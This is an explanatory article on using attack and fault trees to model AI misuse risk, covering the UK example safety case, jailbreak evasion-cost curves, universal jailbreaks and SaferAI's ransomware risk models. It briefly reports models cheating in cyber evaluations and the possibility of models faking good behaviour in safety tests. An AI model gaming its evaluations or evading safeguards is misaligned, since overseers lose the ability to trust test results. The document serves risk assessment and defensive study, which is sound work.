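# Attack trees and fault trees in evaluating the misuse of AI agents

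## How attack trees and fault trees work

An attack tree is a diagram that splits an attacker's goal into the smaller steps that would achieve it. A fault tree has the same form but starts from an accident and works back to the component failures and human errors that could cause it. Engineers have drawn fault trees since the early 1960s, first for missiles and later for other systems such as aircraft and nuclear plants. Computer security specialists took up the idea in the 1990s. People who assess the risks of advanced AI have recently begun using both, mainly because they need a way to combine the results of the separate tests they already run.

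A developer might measure how often testers can get a model to answer questions it should refuse, how well the model scores on a hacking exam, and whether an AI agent (a model that can use tools and take actions on a computer with little supervision) can break out of the isolated machine it runs on. These results are useful, but none of them gives the chance of harm. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) argue that most public estimates of AI risk stop at measuring what models can do, even though a capability score is only an input to a risk model. It leaves out who would attack, which target they would pick, and how they would get from the model's help to actual damage. Touzet and colleagues want assessors to combine a scenario, meaning a step-by-step path from the source of danger to the harm, with an estimate of how likely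 and how bad that path is. Attack trees and fault trees are among the older ways to do this.

### From intent to harm

Suppose someone wants to use an AI agent to break into a company's network. The first obstacle is that the model's developer has trained it to refuse such requests. A jailbreak is an input or method that gets a model to give help its safeguards are meant to block. Jailbreak resistance is how well the model resists these attempts, and testers often report it as the share that succeed.

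Uplift is the increase in an attacker's speed, reach or chance of success that comes from using an AI system, compared with what the same attacker could have managed without it, using a search engine, existing software or a knowledgeable friend. A jailbroken model gives no uplift if it returns nonsense or correctly explains what the attacker already knew.

An agent that carries out the attack itself must also get past action controls, which are limits outside the model on what the agent can do. Examples include a sandbox (an isolated environment), an allow-list of the programs and websites the agent may use, and a database role that can read records but not change them. These controls can block a command even when the model complies with the attacker's request.

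The path runs from intent to harm through the jailbreak, the uplift and the action controls. Not every misuse passes through all of these points, which is one reason to draw a tree rather than a line. Someone who only wants advice never runs into an action control, because they carry out the actions themselves. Someone with a copy of a model that has no safeguards doesn't need a jailbreak.

The tests also produce different kinds of numbers. A jailbreak rate is a share of attempts, uplift is a difference between two conditions, and a sandbox test may produce little more than a list of failed escapes. Even the jailbreak rate, which looks most like a probability, is hard to use because the same 5% can describe two different situations. If each attempt independently has a 5% chance of success, an attacker who tries a hundred times succeeds at least once with probability 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, which is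 over 99%. But if the model has a weakness on one request in twenty and none on the rest, the hundredth try at one of the other requests may be no more likely to work than the first.

### Where the diagrams came from

Bell Telephone Laboratories devised the fault tree for the US Air Force to evaluate the launch control system of the Minuteman nuclear missile. Ericson (1999) credits H. Watson, working with A. Mearns, and dates the work to about 1961. Boeing, which later applied the technique to Minuteman, gives the year as 1962.

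Similar diagrams appeared in security three decades later, when Weiss published threat logic trees in 1991. Kordy, Piètre-Cambacédès and Schweitzer (2014) count these as the first graphical technique for modelling attacks, and they think the obvious resemblance to fault trees suggests that the security diagrams have their roots in safety engineering. The name "attack trees" came from the cryptographer Bruce Schneier, who described the method in a patent filed in 1996, *Method and apparatus for analyzing information systems using stored tree database structures*, and then for a much wider readership in a magazine article, *Attack Trees* (1999).

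Schneier explained how to draw a tree and calculate with it, but never formally defined what a tree means. Mantel and Probst (2019) recount that other researchers criticised this ambiguity. In *Foundations of Attack Trees* (2005), Mauw and Oostdijk defined a tree as standing for a set of attacks, each of which is a collection of bottom-level steps. Their smallest example, getting into a building illegally, has three attacks: steal the key and open the door, force the lock and open the door, or pick the lock and open the door. Two trees that look different mean the same thing if they produce the same set of attacks. The definition deliberately ignores the order of the steps. This simplifies the mathematics, but order matters with an AI agent, where the jailbreak has to come before the agent helps.

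### Opening a safe

Schneier's standard example is a burglar who wants to open a safe. This goal is the root, at the top of the diagram. Below it are four ways in: learn the combination, pick the lock, cut the safe open, or arrange for the installer to fit it badly. Any one of them is enough, so they meet at an OR gate. A step with nothing below it is a leaf. Picking the lock is a leaf, but learning the combination splits further, because the burglar might find it written down or get it from someone who knows it. The burglar might get it from that person through a bribe, blackmail, a threat or eavesdropping. Eavesdropping requires the burglar to be listening while the person says the combination. These two conditions are leaves that meet at an AND gate, where every branch below must succeed.

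The table shows the tree with the figures from Schneier's patent. Schneier made them up for illustration, but they are complete, so we can calculate with them. The last column gives the probability that an attacker who has reached the gate above will try that branch rather than a neighbouring one.

| Step | Cost | Chance it works | Chance of being tried |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open the safe (OR) | $10,000 | | |
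| 1. Learn the combination (OR) | $20,000 | | 25% |
| 1.1. Find it on paper | $75,000 | 30% | 40% |
| 1.2. Get it from a person (OR) | $20,000 | | 60% |
| 1.2.1. Bribe | $60,000 | 25% | 25% |
| 1.2.2. Blackmail | $100,000 | 15% | 15% |
| 1.2.3. Threat | $20,000 | 15% | 10% |
| 1.2.4. Eavesdropping (AND) | $60,000 | | 50% |
| 1.2.4.1. Listen in | $20,000 | 60% | |
| 1.2.4.2. Get the person talking | $40,000 | 20% | |
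| 2. Pick the lock | $30,000 | 70% | 30% |
| 3. Cut the safe open | $10,000 | 80% | 30% |
| 4. Have it badly installed | $100,000 | 15% | 15% |

The analyst assigns a cost to each leaf and works upwards. An AND gate takes the sum of its branches, and an OR gate takes the cheapest. Eavesdropping therefore costs $60,000, the sum of its $20,000 and $40,000 branches. The cheapest way to get the combination from a person is to threaten them, at $20,000, and this is also the cheapest way to learn the combination. Cutting the safe open costs $10,000, less than any other attack, so the root takes that value.

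The 1999 article uses the same safe but swaps some of the costs, so the bribe costs $20,000 and the threat apparently costs $60,000. To test a defence, Schneier has the owner pay the employee more, because the bribe is the cheapest attack that needs no special equipment. This raises the cost of a successful bribe by $60,000, to $80,000, but the cost of the cheapest such attack rises by only $40,000, to $60,000, because the burglar hires thugs instead.

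A second example, which bears more directly on AI testing, is Schneier's tree for reading someone's email when it is encrypted with the program PGP. In the patent's illustrative figures, breaking the RSA encryption costs $100 million, but the cheapest way to read the message costs $25,000, because an attacker can get the private key without breaking the encryption. Someone who tested only the encryption would find it very strong but learn almost nothing about whether the message was safe. Likewise, someone who finds that a model resists nearly every jailbreak learns almost nothing about the safety of a deployment where the attacker can get the same help another way.

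Fault tree analysts often want a list of combinations more than a single number. A minimal cut set is a combination of leaves that is enough to bring about the root, but would not be if any leaf were removed. The safe's tree has eight minimal cut sets, of which seven contain a single leaf and the eighth is the eavesdropping pair. Single-leaf sets deserve attention first because nothing else has to go wrong. Touzet and colleagues recommend using cut sets to choose which paths to quantify when there are too many to quantify them all.

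Analysts often pair the fault tree with an event tree, which works forward from one initiating event instead of backward from a failure. The event tree branches on whether each safety function then works or fails. At each branching point, analysts use a fault tree to estimate the probability that the function fails.

None of this helps with attacks nobody thought of. Schneier's patent suggests adding leaves for unknown attacks under OR gates and assigning them a cost based on how hard the analyst has looked, low after an afternoon and high after months. An analyst who does this acknowledges the gap, but the solution is not very satisfying. If the other figures are right, the cheapest real attack costs no more than the cheapest one on the diagram, because a forgotten branch under an OR gate can only help the attacker.

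### Putting in probabilities

Probabilities need different rules from costs. The standard formulas for two steps A and B are:

AND gate: P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B)

OR gate: P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A)P(B)

The subtraction in the OR formula removes the cases where both happen, which the plain sum counts twice. With the safe, eavesdropping works with probability 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12. A burglar who tries both to pick the lock and to cut the safe open gets in with probability 0.7 + 0.8 − 0.56 = 0.94. (The patent itself gives plain addition for an OR gate with independent branches. That must be a slip, because 0.7 and 0.8 add up to more than 1.)

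Both formulas depend on the independence assumption, which is that one step or safeguard failing tells us nothing about whether another will fail. Without it, the AND gate needs the chain rule, which holds always:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

Each factor is now the probability that a step succeeds given that the earlier steps have succeeded. The probability for an OR gate likewise becomes P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B), where the last term comes from the chain rule.

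The difference can be very large. Take two safeguards that each fail one time in ten, and always on the same occasions:

Product: 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. Chain rule: 0.1 × 1 = 0.1.

The product is too low by a factor of ten. If each safeguard failed one time in a thousand, it would be too low by a factor of a thousand, so the error is worst for the rare, serious events that people build these trees to analyze. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when several safeguards fail through one shared cause. The product can also be too high, because the true chance that both safeguards fail is zero if they never fail together. If we know only that each fails one time in ten, the chance that both fail could be anywhere from 0 to 0.1.

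Testing will rarely catch the mistake. One cut set in Ericson's teaching material consists of four events, with a probability of 1.7 × 10⁻⁷, or about one in six million. Nobody will confirm a probability that small by watching the system. The analyst calculates it from the larger probabilities of the individual events, so its accuracy depends on the rule for combining them.

Applying the chain rule to an AI agent requires measurements that separate tests do not provide. The second factor is the uplift an attacker gets from a model after a jailbreak has worked, which may differ from what the same model can do in a test without a jailbreak. The third is the chance that an action control fails against the commands a jailbroken and competent agent would send. An end-to-end test instead runs a whole attack path through the system and counts how often it reaches the end. This measures the joint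 probability directly, without assuming independence, but it costs more and covers only the paths that testers chose to run. Touzet and colleagues list dependence between steps among the difficulties of quantifying AI risk, and find that published attempts tend to overlook it.

### When one leaf appears twice

Working upwards through a tree can give the wrong answer when the same leaf sits under more than one branch, even if all the leaves are independent. This repetition is common in practice. In Schneier's tree for a university payment card, for example, the sub-goal of keeping the attacker's card off the hotlist appears in three places.

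*Efficient Algorithms for Quantitative Attack Tree Analysis* (2021) gives a small example in which the attacker needs (a or b) and also (b or c), where a costs 3, b costs 1 and c costs 4. A bottom-up calculation takes the cheaper option at each OR gate, which is b both times, and adds the two costs at the AND gate to get 2. But b satisfies both OR gates and the attacker only has to do it once, so the cheapest attack costs 1.

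Probabilities go wrong in the same way. Suppose a and c never work and b works half the time. Each OR gate then has a value of 0.5, and the AND gate multiplies them to get 0.25. But the attack succeeds whenever b does, so the correct probability is 0.5. A shared leaf acts as two events that always occur together, although the drawing hides this, so the product is wrong for the same reason as before.

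The answer of 2 is wrong if a step that appears twice in the tree is performed only once. Mauw and Oostdijk also allow shared steps, but in their definition the attacker performs such a step twice and it counts twice, so 2 is correct. An analyst therefore has to settle which meaning applies. With a jailbreak, for example, an attacker who has got past the safeguards once may not need to do so again for the rest of the session, or may have to start again with every request.

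Mauw and Oostdijk also worked out which quantities an analyst can validly calculate from the bottom up. Each gate's rule must give the same result however its inputs are ordered and grouped, and the AND rule must distribute over the OR rule, as multiplication distributes over addition. The cost of the cheapest attack and the minimum skill an attack requires both meet these conditions, but the cost of defending against every attack does not. Suppose an attack needs step x and either y or z, and that blocking x costs 1 while blocking y or z costs 5 each. Working up the tree gives a defence cost of 1, the cost of blocking x. Listing the two possible attacks and adding up the cheapest defence against each gives 2, because this counts the cost of blocking x twice.

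Fault tree analysts knew about the problem with shared leaves long before security researchers rediscovered it. According to *Efficient and Generic Algorithms for Quantitative Attack Tree Analysis* (2022), many existing methods for such trees handle only one kind of quantity, such as cost or probability, and others rely on slow general-purpose tools. The algorithms in both of these papers convert the tree into a binary decision diagram, a kind of flowchart in which each step checks one leaf and no route checks the same leaf twice. In the example, the flowchart could start with b. If the attacker does b, the attack is complete at a cost of 1. If not, the attacker needs both a and c, at a cost of 7. The minimum cost is therefore 1, which is correct.

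Once the flowchart is built, the calculation takes time proportional to its size, but the flowchart can be exponentially larger than the tree. The 2021 paper proves that the general problem is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves it quickly in every case. This hardly matters for a tree with a few dozen leaves. In AI risk work, noticing that two boxes with different labels are the same event is harder than the calculation.

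### Components fail, attackers choose

Schneier's patent treats accidents and attacks as one problem. It describes safety as "the security of a system with entropy as the attacker" and says the mechanism of analysis can be exactly the same. This is true of the gates and cut sets but not of the probabilities, because an attacker chooses among the alternatives under an OR gate. A valve fails at some rate regardless of which other valves have failed or what the outcome would be, and an engineer can estimate that rate by observing enough valves over enough years.

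In the safe example, the chance of a break-in depends on how burglars behave, even when the tree and the success rates stay the same. If a burglar tries every branch, and the branches are independent, the formulas give a 98% chance that the safe opens. This is the natural calculation for a fault tree, where every component is exposed to failure all the time. A burglar who makes one attempt and picks the best method cuts the safe open and succeeds 80% of the time. If burglars choose branches in the proportions in the table's last column, 53% of them succeed. Those proportions will change when the defences do. If the safe is made impossible to cut, assuming fixed proportions gives a risk of 29%, but a burglar who adapts picks the lock and succeeds 70% of the time.

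Schneier knew about the problem, so the patent separates the chance that an attack works from the chance that someone tries it. The 1999 article adds that the analyst must know who the attackers are. Organised criminals can pay for expensive attacks and will risk prison, while bored graduate students usually won't resort to bribery or blackmail, so different parts of the same tree matter for each group.

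In *The Attacker Does not Always Hold the Initiative*, Horne, Mauw and Tiu distinguish OR gates where the attacker chooses the branch from those where the environment or an active defender does. Taking the cheapest branch makes sense only where the attacker has the choice. For example, an attacker who needs a particular kind of employee to be on duty cannot choose who is working.

AI agents are also hard to analyse with these trees. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) points out that an engineer can divide a power grid into generators, lines and breakers, look up how often each fails, and combine the rates, but nobody can yet divide a neural network into parts like that. An AI system can also find new ways to fail that are not on the diagram, and its developer may change its behaviour with the next release. The paper asks assessors to estimate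 probabilities in broad bands, such as orders of magnitude, instead of giving precise figures.

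## A UK example safety case: from jailbreak effort to risk

If skilled testers need forty hours to jailbreak a model, the developer still has to decide whether that is enough. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, published in May 2025 by Joshua Clymer, Jonah Weinbaum and colleagues, works through a method for deciding. They came from Redwood Research (an AI safety research group), MATS (a training programme for AI safety researchers), MIT, and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI, a government body that tests advanced models). The developer in their example is hypothetical and the parameters are illustrative, so the results don't describe any real model. The example is useful because it goes all the way from a jailbreak test to an estimate of damage per year.

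A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The British nuclear industry formally introduced the idea in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). In the example, the attackers are novices who would need weeks or months of help from an AI assistant. The top claim is that the assistant doesn't raise the risk from some class of harms above a set threshold. Three claims support it: only one route to harm matters, the safeguards and procedures keep the risk from that route below the threshold, and the safeguards will stay in place. All three have to be true, so in an attack tree they would meet at an AND gate.

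The example builds on a five-step process in AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, published three months earlier. A developer states what its safeguards must prevent and which attackers it has in mind, lists the safeguards, gathers evidence on how well they work, plans regular reassessment, and then decides whether the evidence and the plan are good enough. Clymer and colleagues present their safety case as a way to carry out the last step.

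### Measuring how hard the safeguards are to evade

The developer first assembles a set of harmful requests that covers each stage of the route to harm, in about the proportions a real attacker would need. If some requests are too dangerous to show to testers, the developer can use safer stand-ins, but has to show that it trained the safeguards to refuse these as thoroughly as the real requests. The people who build the safeguards don't see the set, so they can't tune the model to refuse those particular requests.

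A red team, a group that attacks the system on the developer's behalf, then tries to get the system to answer the requests. Contractors earn a flat wage plus a bonus for success, and members of the public can join through a bounty programme that pays only for success. None of them should hold shares in the developer, because a successful attack might delay a launch. They can word their inputs however they like, take the requests in any order, and use any resource a novice attacker would have, including jailbreaks that other people sell.

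A tester submits the useful parts of the model's answers and receives a score between 0 and 1, based on how helpful they are compared with an answer from the unprotected model. This comparison partly accounts for jailbreaks that make the model less capable. When the score is high enough, the request counts as fulfilled and the tester moves on to another.

The result is an evasion-cost curve, E(r), which gives the total time spent evading the safeguards to get r requests fulfilled. The curve climbs steadily if every request needs a new jailbreak, but if the tester finds a universal jailbreak, one that works across a wide range of harmful requests, it rises once and then stays nearly flat.

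Patching is meant to stop the curve from staying flat. The hypothetical developer looks for successful jailbreaks and updates the safeguards against them every 24 hours. But in a test, someone with a universal jailbreak could get every request in the set fulfilled before the first patch. A real attacker would benefit less from getting so many answers at once, because experts in the example judge that a novice gains nothing from answers beyond the first three each day. During the test, the developer therefore patches after every three fulfilled requests or every 24 hours, whichever comes first.

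*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), a paper on filters that block harmful requests and answers, describes a real test similar to this one. Testers get eight target questions and try to find one method that works on all of them. An answer counts as a success if it earns at least half the score of a model without safeguards. A method that succeeds on more than five of the eight questions counts as a high-risk vulnerability. Testers themselves report how long the method took to develop, which is an unreliable basis for a risk estimate that depends entirely on time.

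AISI has directly measured the effort experts needed to jailbreak two systems released six months apart (*Frontier AI Trends Report*, December 2025). Finding a universal jailbreak for biological misuse took 10 minutes on the first and more than 7 hours on the second, roughly a fortyfold increase. AISI expects that a novice would need far longer. The effort also depends heavily on which requests are tested. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies, who co-wrote the example case, puts it at 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. A developer who tested the wrong requests could therefore get a curve that was wrong by a factor of thirty.

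### Adding the cost of account bans

Developers also ban accounts they catch misusing a model. AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, which introduces the example case, explains that testing every safeguard at once is often impractical, so the developer tests some components separately and combines the results. The main red team works without account bans. A separate team measures how much extra time an attacker needs because of bans, and the developer adds this to the evasion-cost curve. If the main team needs 40 hours to get ten requests fulfilled, and dealing with bans along the way would take an attacker another 20, the corrected figure is 60 hours.

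The second team can't legally do everything a criminal might do to get back in, so experts adjust its result downwards.

Adding the two figures is reasonable only if they describe the same attackers. A developer may use the same monitoring system to block answers and to decide whom to ban. An attacker who gets past that system would avoid both blocks and bans, so adding the average time lost to bans would overstate the difficulty of the best attacks. This is the common-cause problem applied to hours instead of probabilities. The example case partly deals with it by paying the main red team both to get answers and to avoid the monitoring that leads to bans.

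### From hours to expected damage

The second half of the method is the uplift model, which converts the evasion-cost curve into expected damage per year. It needs these quantities:

- a, the expected number of attempts per year;
- D, the expected damage from a successful attempt;
- f(t), the distribution of the time t that attackers are willing to invest;
- p_none(t), the chance that an attempt succeeds after time t with no AI assistant;
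- p_pre(t), the same chance with an unprotected assistant;
- Q, the number of harmful requests an attacker makes per day with an unprotected assistant;
- E(r), the evasion-cost curve.

Threat experts estimate the first four quantities, using tests of what the model can do to help estimate p_pre and Q. E(r) comes from the red team. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) applies expert elicitation, a method for getting usable numbers from experts, to similar risk models.

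The one curve still missing is p_post(t), the chance of success with the protected assistant. Clymer and colleagues get it by shifting the curve for the unprotected one:

p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

An attacker who makes Q requests a day to an unprotected assistant takes r/Q days to make r requests. With safeguards, the same requests take E(r) days longer. Suppose an attacker makes three requests a day and has a 10% chance of success after 90 of them. Without safeguards, this takes 30 days. If evading the safeguards for those 90 requests takes another 60 days, the attacker reaches the same 10% chance after 90 days.

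Safeguards in this model never stop anyone outright. They reduce risk because some attackers run out of time or patience before they have got enough help. The risk for each success curve p(t) is:

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

The integral is the average chance of success across attackers who give up at different times. The uplift from the protected assistant is the risk with it minus the risk with no assistant:

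U = R_post − R_none

Suppose, as an invented example, that there are ten attempts a year and each success causes $100 million of damage. Half the attackers give up after 30 days and the other half after 90. Evading the safeguards takes two days for every day of ordinary work, so someone who spends 30 days with the protected assistant gets only as far as someone who spends 10 days with the unprotected one. We assume this gives them a 4% chance of success.

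| | Success by day 30 | Success by day 90 | Average | Expected damage per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 1% | 2% | 1.5% | $15 million |
| Unprotected assistant | 10% | 20% | 15% | $150 million |
| Protected assistant | 4% | 10% | 7% | $70 million |

The protected assistant adds $55 million of expected damage a year, and the unprotected one would add $135 million. Whether $55 million is acceptable depends on the threshold, which the calculation can't determine.

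The paper's equation for the risk with no AI appears to contain a misprint. It uses p_pre, the curve for the unprotected assistant, although the text defines p_none for this purpose. As printed, the equation would give an uplift of $70 million minus $150 million, or −$80 million, and any safeguard that slowed attackers would make the assistant appear to reduce crime.

Another difficulty with the shifted curve is that Clymer and colleagues define E(r) as a random quantity, since some attackers will be luckier or better than others, but the shift equation uses it as if it were a single number. If nine attackers in ten never get past the safeguards and the tenth has a ready-made jailbreak, the average evasion time is enormous, even though the safeguards barely slow the tenth attacker.

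The equation also underestimates the risk when the safeguards are very good. If the first answer takes a year to extract, the equation gives an attacker who quits after 90 days no chance of success, even though the attacker has a 2% chance with no assistant. A real attacker would carry on without the assistant.

Judging by AISI's measurements, finding one universal jailbreak would not delay the attacker in the invented example much. Suppose a novice needs a full week to find it, many times longer than AISI's expert took, and nobody patches it. The 90 requests then take 37 days instead of 30. A week's delay does little to stop someone who is prepared to work for three months, so most of the protection has to come from patches and bans that make the attacker start again.

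### When one jailbreak reaches everyone

So far the safeguards have stayed equally strong, but after release many more people can look for weaknesses. They may not want to cause harm themselves, but if one of them publishes a universal jailbreak, every novice attacker can use it.

The hypothetical developer has three policies to deal with this. It releases the assistant only if the estimated risk is below the threshold, keeps red-teaming while the assistant is available, and corrects the problem within one month if an evaluation predicts that the risk will exceed the threshold. Correcting it could mean improving the safeguards or, in an extreme case, restricting access. The paper acknowledges that the one-month limit is arbitrary.

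To check whether a month is fast enough, the example safety case simulates the deployment many times. Attackers start at random dates, and at a chosen moment a universal jailbreak makes the safeguards useless. Attackers already partway through keep their progress and continue at the speed the unprotected assistant allows. In the invented example, someone 30 days into an attempt has a 4% chance of success. Reaching 10% would have taken another 60 days, but with the jailbreak it takes only another 20.

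In the simulation, the estimated risk climbs after the jailbreak appears and crosses the threshold three months later. The delay exists because attempts take a long time, and hardly anyone is close to finishing one on the day the jailbreak appears. Clymer and colleagues conclude that a one-month response is fast enough.

The three months run from when the jailbreak appears, but the one month runs from when the developer discovers that the risk is too high, so the developer has about two months to notice. That should be plenty for a jailbreak on a public website, but a small group that keeps one to itself could go undetected for longer. Clymer and colleagues also assume that the jailbreak doesn't change the number or timing of attempts. News of a working jailbreak might well attract people who would otherwise not have tried, and the risk would then cross the threshold sooner.

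This scenario matters because the basic uplift model treats attempts as independent, which can understate the chance of a very bad year. The assumption doesn't affect expected damage, since ten attempts with a 7% chance each give 0.7 expected successes whether or not they are linked. If the attempts are independent, three or more succeed in about 3% of years. But suppose a universal jailbreak circulates in one year out of three, raising the chance of success to 15%, and the chance is 3% in the other years. The average is still 7%, but three or more attempts now succeed in about 6% of years.

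The bigger problem is that the 7% comes from tests of the safeguards on a particular day. AISI's two measurements show how quickly it could change. The 10-minute attack used a weakness that was already public, while the 7-hour attack required a new method. If someone published the new method and the developer didn't patch it, the next attacker might also need only minutes. The safety case requires the average red-team member to be more skilled than the average novice, but meeting that requirement gives little reassurance, because novices can use the methods of the most skilled person who publishes.

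A universal jailbreak is a realistic possibility. AISI's testers had found one for every system they had examined, according to its trends report. In February 2026 AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Automation also makes hours of human effort a less useful measure, since an attacker can pay for computing instead.

### Six assumptions, and the weakest of them

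Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions behind the uplift model. They admit that some are false but think all can be made conservative, meaning that any error would overstate the risk.

1. Novices can cause large-scale harm by this route only if they spend at least two weeks on it.
2. A fixed number of attempts takes place each year, spread evenly over time.
3. Each attempt is independent.
4. The assistant affects risk only by changing how much time an attempt requires.
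5. Attackers make the same requests, in the same order, as they would with an unprotected assistant, and simply spend longer evading safeguards.
6. Attackers aim for a fixed number of answers per day and gain little from more.

Some of these assumptions are fairly easy to make conservative. The developer can set the daily number of requests at the highest level that experts consider useful. The fourth assumption is false if a capable assistant leads more people to try or makes each success more damaging, but high estimates of a and D would cover most of the error.

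The fifth looks weakest, because real attackers can change their plans when they meet resistance. They might look elsewhere for the answers that are hardest to get from the assistant, or use it only when they have no other source. In the earlier example, evasion added 60 days over 90 requests. If the attacker can get 60 of the answers from another source just as quickly, and evasion takes the same time per request, it adds only 20 days. The attempt then takes 50 days instead of 90, so the developer's estimate of the risk is too low.

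Letting the red team start with the easiest requests offsets some of this, since a real attacker would need the difficult answers too. But testers score only for what they extract from the developer's assistant, so the test doesn't measure how much of the work an attacker could do with a different assistant.

Other assistants can be much easier to jailbreak. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (July 2026), the research organisation FAR.AI compared four leading models under identical conditions and estimated what it would cost an attacker to jailbreak each one reliably for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The estimated cost was under $300 each for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated $14,000. An attacker can avoid the stronger safeguards by using a less protected model for any task it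 does well enough.

This also complicates the comparison with "no AI assistant". If a rival's poorly protected model already gives attackers most of the help they need, a new assistant adds little, and its developer can truthfully report a small uplift. Every developer could truthfully report this while overall risk remained high.

### Objections and limits

Researchers have cited the example case in later work, including *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). The most detailed criticism comes from Feakins, Habli and Morgan, who work in safety assurance, the field from which AI researchers borrowed the safety case. They place the example among the AI safety cases that deal only with deployment or say little about development. They argue that an aircraft is safe to fly because engineers made careful decisions throughout its design, and that test flights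 are only part of the evidence. By the same reasoning, an AI developer who tests a finished model and finds the risk low enough has left out most of what a safety case is supposed to contain.

The criticism is fair, although the hypothetical developer does keep testing after release. Decisions made during training, such as whether to remove dangerous material from the data, could affect the calculation by lowering the success curve, but the safety case contains no argument about whether the developer made those decisions well.

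Feakins and colleagues also discuss an objection by Ryan Greenblatt, who argues on Redwood Research's own blog that safety cases harm people's reasoning and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. This example illustrates the danger, since at least six of its supporting claims rest wholly or partly on expert assessment, including the claims that the requests are representative and that the uplift model's assumptions are conservative. If the same few experts make all of these judgements, a single blind spot could undermine several claims at once, even though they appear as separate supports in the argument.

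The safety case also depends on the model behaving in tests as it would in use. Clymer and colleagues argued in 2025 that models didn't appear able to fake good behaviour reliably enough to get through safety testing. That argument needs checking again for each new model. In July 2026 AISI reported that models had cheated in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Such cheating makes test results a less straightforward guide to what a model will do, although it is different from hiding dangerous behaviour.

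Clymer and colleagues call the uplift model "a toy model with highly uncertain parameters" and ask readers to treat the results with caution wherever a safety case is sensitive to the model's details. Developers can choose pessimistic parameter values, but if they do so everywhere, the evaluation will raise false alarms and burden them for no benefit.

The method is hard to apply to harms that need only a few requests, because evading the safeguards then adds little time. Fast harms are also a problem, since a response that takes a month comes too late if a universal jailbreak lets someone do serious damage within days. The paper leaves such cases to future work. When there are many routes to the same harm, it is also hard to assemble a representative set of requests. The paper suggests testing an especially easy task, on the reasoning that attackers who can't jailbreak the model for that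 task probably can't do it for the others.

The safety case covers an assistant that answers questions through an API, the connection through which users and their software send requests to the model. It relies partly on evidence that the assistant can't cause large-scale harm on its own. An agent that can run programs and use accounts might take hundreds of actions in an hour, so it wouldn't be safe to assume the two-week minimum or the limit of three useful answers a day. The uplift model also has no term for controls on an agent's actions.

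## SaferAI's nine models of AI-assisted cyberattacks

In the UK example case, experts estimate how likely an attacker is to succeed after a given amount of time, so they have to judge the whole attack at once. SaferAI, a research organisation that works on AI risk management, instead splits an attack into steps and asks about each one separately. It published this approach in three papers in December 2025. Touzet and colleagues make the general case for risk modelling. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* sets out the procedure, and *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies it to nine kinds of cyberattack.

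Developers have some reason to want such a procedure because, according to Touzet and colleagues, the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice calls on the companies that sign it to model systemic risks. SaferAI hopes its method will work for all the risks the Code counts as systemic, including biological weapons and loss of control over AI. By the end of 2025, however, it had tested the method in depth only on cyberattacks.

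### Four numbers multiplied together

Each model estimates expected damage per year:

Risk = attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance of success × damage per success

SaferAI separates the first two numbers because AI could raise either. It might bring in criminals who couldn't previously manage an attack, or let existing criminals attack more often.

The most fully documented model covers ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock a company's files and demand payment. Groups of about ten people with around $1 million in resources attack companies with 75 to 250 employees. Murray and colleagues estimate that, without useful help from AI, ten groups each make 200 attempts a year, 6.4% of attempts succeed, and each success does about $0.8 million of damage. Multiplying these figures gives $102 million in damage a year. About four fifths of the damage is the cost of recovering from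 the attack, and the rest is ransom.

The 6.4% comes from a longer multiplication. MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attacker behaviour, lists 14 tactics, which are goals an attacker may need to achieve. SaferAI includes a tactic as a step only if failing at it would end the attack. The table shows the steps for the ransomware model, with rounded values for discovery and exfiltration.

| Step | Chance of success without AI |
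|---|---|
| Initial access: getting into the network | 60% |
| Execution: running malicious code | 50% |
| Privilege escalation: gaining administrator rights | 70% |
| Discovery: learning what is on the network | 80% |
| Lateral movement: reaching other machines | 65% |
| Collection: gathering files | 90% |
| Command and control: staying in contact with the malicious code | 90% |
| Exfiltration: copying the files out | 90% |
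| Impact: locking the victim's files | 80% |

Each step has at least a 50% chance of success, but only about one attempt in sixteen succeeds because the chances of the nine steps are multiplied together. Small changes to each step therefore have a large combined effect. If AI raised each of the nine chances by 10% of its value, the overall chance would more than double. Similarly, if an expert's estimates were all 10% too low, the overall estimate would be less than 40% of the correct value.

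The baseline figures come from law enforcement, security companies, surveys and past cases. A specialist reviewed each model. To test whether a reviewer would notice mistakes, SaferAI falsified three of the twelve probabilities in one model, along with the reasons given for them. The reviewer objected to all three. This is encouraging, but the test involved only one reviewer, and a deliberately false number may be easier to spot than an honest mistake.

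Murray and colleagues considered full attack trees but decided against them. A detailed tree describes one particular network, and AI might help attackers more on some networks than on others. Data are scarce at that level of detail, and experts would have had to estimate far more numbers. The SaferAI models are therefore shallow trees, with a long AND gate at the top and a few smaller gates below it.

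### AND, OR and CHOICE

The smaller gates appear where SaferAI breaks a tactic into techniques, the specific methods an attacker might use. SaferAI does this only when AI's help is likely to differ from one technique to another. It leaves the tactic whole when nobody knows which techniques an attacker would use, as is often the case with state attackers.

The models combine the techniques using three rules. AND and OR work as in any attack tree, and OR assumes that the attacker can try every method in the same attack. SaferAI adds a third rule, CHOICE, for cases where any one method is enough but the attacker can try only one. For example, a spy could send stolen data out over the network or have an insider carry it out of the building, but switching from one to the other partway through would risk exposure.

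OR applies to the burglar who tried every way into Schneier's safe, and CHOICE to the one who had a single attempt. If two methods each work 40% of the time, the chance of success is 64% under OR and 40% under CHOICE.

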